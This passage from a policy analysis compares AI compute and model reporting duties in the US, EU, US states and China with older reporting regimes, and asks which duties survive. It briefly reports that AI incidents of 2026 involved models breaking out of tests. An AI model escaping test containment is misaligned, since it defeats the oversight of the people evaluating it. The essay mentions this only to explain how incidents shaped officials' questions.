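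### The AI cases compared

The column after the name gives each duty's legal form, because that is the usual explanation for why a duty lasts. There is little public information on staff, so several entries list an office without its size.

| Case | Legal form | Who can undo it, and how | Staff | Who benefits from keeping it | Has data collection begun? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
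| US developer and cluster reports | Executive order using the Defense Production Act | The president, by signature | Existing BIS survey staff | Officials planning for defense industry | One survey in 2024 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US cloud customer identification | Executive orders and a proposed rule | The president, or Commerce by not finishing | No dedicated office known | Investigators of hacking | No | Never in force |
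| US remote-access licenses | BIS rule under a 2018 statute | BIS, by a new rule without prior comments | BIS licensing staff | Supporters of export controls in both parties | Just starting | In force since November |
| EU notice for large models | EU regulation | Parliament and Council, by amending it; the Commission can raise the threshold | 36 in the responsible unit in July | The AI Office and safety groups | Since August 2025; number of notices not public | In force |
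| California's SB 53 | State statute | The legislature, Congress or a court | Office of Emergency Services | State officials and safety groups | Since January; no totals published | In force |
| New York and Illinois laws | State statutes | The same | State offices paid for by developers | Those offices and, in Illinois, auditors | No | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| Federal early access to models | Executive order | The president, by signature | NSA and a Commerce center | Banks and others that need early warning of cyber risks | Testing seems to have begun | Voluntary |
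| EU data center database | Directive and delegated regulation | Parliament and Council, or the Commission for the details | Commission and national energy offices | Energy planners | Since 2024, with gaps | In force |
| US data center survey | Agency survey | EIA or the White House budget office | EIA statisticians | Grid planners and senators of both parties | Pilots only | Proposed |
| Chinese AI service filings | Rules issued by agencies | The agencies that issued them | The CAC and provincial offices | The CAC, for content control | Since 2023 | 1,245 services and growing |

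### Statutes and executive orders

The table only partly supports the simplest explanation, which is that duties last if they rest on a statute and lapse if they rest on executive action. A president did end the one American duty that had begun collecting data under an executive order, and none of the statutes has been repealed or struck down. But the company register also rested on a statute, and three cabinet members emptied it without asking Congress. China's filings rest on agency rules, yet they are growing faster than anything else in the table.

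A duty is safer when more people have to agree before it stops working. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, only three members of the same administration had to agree. The EU's notice is safer. The Commission could raise the threshold until almost nobody had to report, but the European Parliament or the Council can block such a change. In the three American states, only the legislature can change the threshold, although an agency could weaken the duties by asking few questions.

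The margin by which a law passed is a mixed guide to whether it will last. Patashnik and Zelizer expect more trouble for a law that passed narrowly on party lines. The AI Act passed easily, by 523 votes to 46 in the European Parliament. Yet the company register and the Medicare drug law also had broad support at the start. Such support may mean only that few legislators had felt the law's burdens when they voted.

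### An ordinary purpose

A register that officials need for everyday work has defenders inside the government. Bank reports help with tax and drug cases, and China's filings help the CAC control what chatbots say. This is the best explanation for the Chinese case, which the form of law cannot explain.

But the company register also had an ordinary purpose, because police and prosecutors wanted it to trace money. Perhaps such a purpose protects a register only once officials depend on the data. Investigators had used bank reports for decades, while the company register had been open for only about fifteen months when it lost its American filers. If so, the 2023 AI duty was at its weakest when Trump took office, because BIS had run one survey and no other agency is known to have relied on the answers.

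This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Data that officials depend on are usually data they have collected for a long time, so dependence and age go together.

### Several jurisdictions at once

A reporting duty can last longer when more than one government imposes it or relies on it. When the federal AI duty ended, state law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU went ahead on its own schedule. States are now suing to save the company register because their prosecutors lose information too. Nuclear safeguards had even wider support because many governments wanted assurance about their neighbors.

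The protection is weaker than the number of laws suggests. New York and Illinois copied so much from California that a single act of Congress could override all three states' laws. Overlap can even help the opponents of a duty. When the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025, it argued that the harm was reduced because banks would still collect owners' names. A future US administration could likewise argue that a federal AI duty would be a needless burden because the EU already receives notices of large models and the states already receive incident reports. That argument would be easy to make but poor, because the EU does not ask where the chips are and need not share its notices with Washington.

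### A triggering incident

The older reporting systems grew mostly after shocks. Drug money, the attacks of 2001 and Iraq's secret program each led to wider reporting duties within a few years. AI reporting has begun to follow the same pattern. Anthropic's Mythos model led the Trump administration to ask for early access, and the hack of Hugging Face was followed by the federal demand for incident reports and by new plans in California.

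In each case the incident shaped the questions that officials asked. Iraq had hidden whole facilities, so the Additional Protocol dealt with hidden facilities. The AI incidents of 2026 involved models that broke out of tests, so officials asked about breakouts. None of these involved a secret training run or an unknown cluster. An incident that did might quickly lead to a duty to report compute, but nobody can plan on one happening.

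Shocks also explain why reporting duties grow better than they explain why those duties last. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that a law's origin in a crisis can make it easier to attack once the crisis is over. Their example is the financial rules Congress passed after the 2008 crash. The new incident reporting duties could be vulnerable in the same way if 2027 passes without a major hack.

### What a short record can and cannot settle

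Among the AI cases, only the change of government in January 2025 brought in leaders hostile to an existing reporting duty. That duty was new, rested on an executive order, served no everyday purpose and belonged to an unpopular larger package. Any of these features could explain why it lapsed. Comparing it with the surviving duties does not help much, because no hostile majority has yet had the chance to repeal them.

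The EU notice had been in force for sixteen months by December 2026. Suppose such a law had a 5% chance each year of ending or changing form, about the rate for young spending programs. It would get through sixteen months untouched with a probability of:

0.95^(16/12) ≈ 93%

Even with a risk of 30% a year, which would make the law very fragile, the figure would be 62%, so its survival so far is consistent with both levels of risk. The three precedents do not settle the matter either, because they differ in almost every way and became well known partly for their dramatic histories. Obscure reporting duties that faded away would be better evidence, but few people have written about them.

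### The argument that early duties build skill

Supporters of partial duties point out that governments can extend a working system much faster than they can create one. BIS and China's CAC both built their AI work on existing surveys or forms, and the IAEA already had inspectors and legal agreements when Iraq's program came to light. A developer that has already set up its accounts to calculate training compute can also answer the next question with less work, which is the increasing return that Pierson describes.

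Critics can reply that the skill is lost when the duty ends. There is no sign that the November 2026 BIS rule on remote access drew on the answers to the 2024 survey. Companies' familiarity with a form may not help much either. Many American businesses had already learned to file with FinCEN, but this did not save the register.

The reply holds for skills that only one small program uses. It is less convincing when the duty sits in an agency with other lasting work, because the staff remain even if the duty ends. BIS, for example, still has its survey powers and its industrial analysts. Definitions can also last, as the federal threshold did in state law. So far, early duties seem to have left behind mostly wording and only rarely data.

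### The argument that early duties do harm

The most concrete objection to setting a threshold early is that the first one tends to stay in place, when a lawmaker who waited might have chosen a better measure. The 2023 order's threshold was meant to be temporary, but it is now law in three states, and the EU does not appear to have replaced its own.

Defenders answer that waiting has no obvious end, because any number will go out of date while training compute keeps growing. They add that a threshold set too low does little harm. The authority gets more reports than it needs, as happened with the $10,000 rule for banks, but it does not miss the largest cases. This argument is good for a notice that takes little effort to file, but weaker where the same threshold also brings costly safety duties, because companies caught by an outdated number then have good reason to object.

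A second worry is backlash. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, urge analysts to ask before a policy is adopted whether it will strengthen or undermine its own support. The company register undermined its support by requiring millions of small businesses to fill in a form under threat of fines, which gave their owners a reason to complain to Congress. A badly received AI duty could similarly turn politicians against any monitoring of compute, and leave a later government in a worse position than if nobody had tried.

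The scale is very different, however. FinCEN estimated that its exemption would save companies 91.5 million hours a year, while BIS expected its AI rule to take 5,000, spread over at most 15 companies. There is little evidence that the paperwork turned anyone against the 2023 duty. That duty ended along with an order that also covered discrimination, jobs and much else, so a separate law on compute reporting might have met less hostility. Still, 15 rich companies can organize opposition more easily than millions of small ones. The duties they have accepted, such as the Illinois law that OpenAI endorsed, don't require any figures on compute. A duty may last because it requires so little, but it would then be less useful to a government that wants to enforce a limit.

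The most serious objection to reporting duties is that they can give false assurance. Before 1991, regular inspections at Tuwaitha helped Iraq appear to be keeping its promises. Politicians could similarly point to a list of notified models or registered developers as proof that they had AI under control, even though the list left out unreleased models, foreign clusters and anything a company chose to understate. Maintaining the list might then take money and attention that should go to inspection.

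As supporters can point out, the inspectors' failure in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, and without an inspection system there would have been nothing to repair. But the repair took six years. At the recent growth rate, frontier training compute would rise at least four-thousandfold in that time, so an authority that waited for a scandal to expose the gaps in its records could act far too late. A partial duty is safer if the authority publishes an estimate of what its records miss, for example by comparing the number of clusters in its files with outside estimates from satellite images. The gap between the official and industry counts of Dutch data centers suggests how much such a comparison can reveal.
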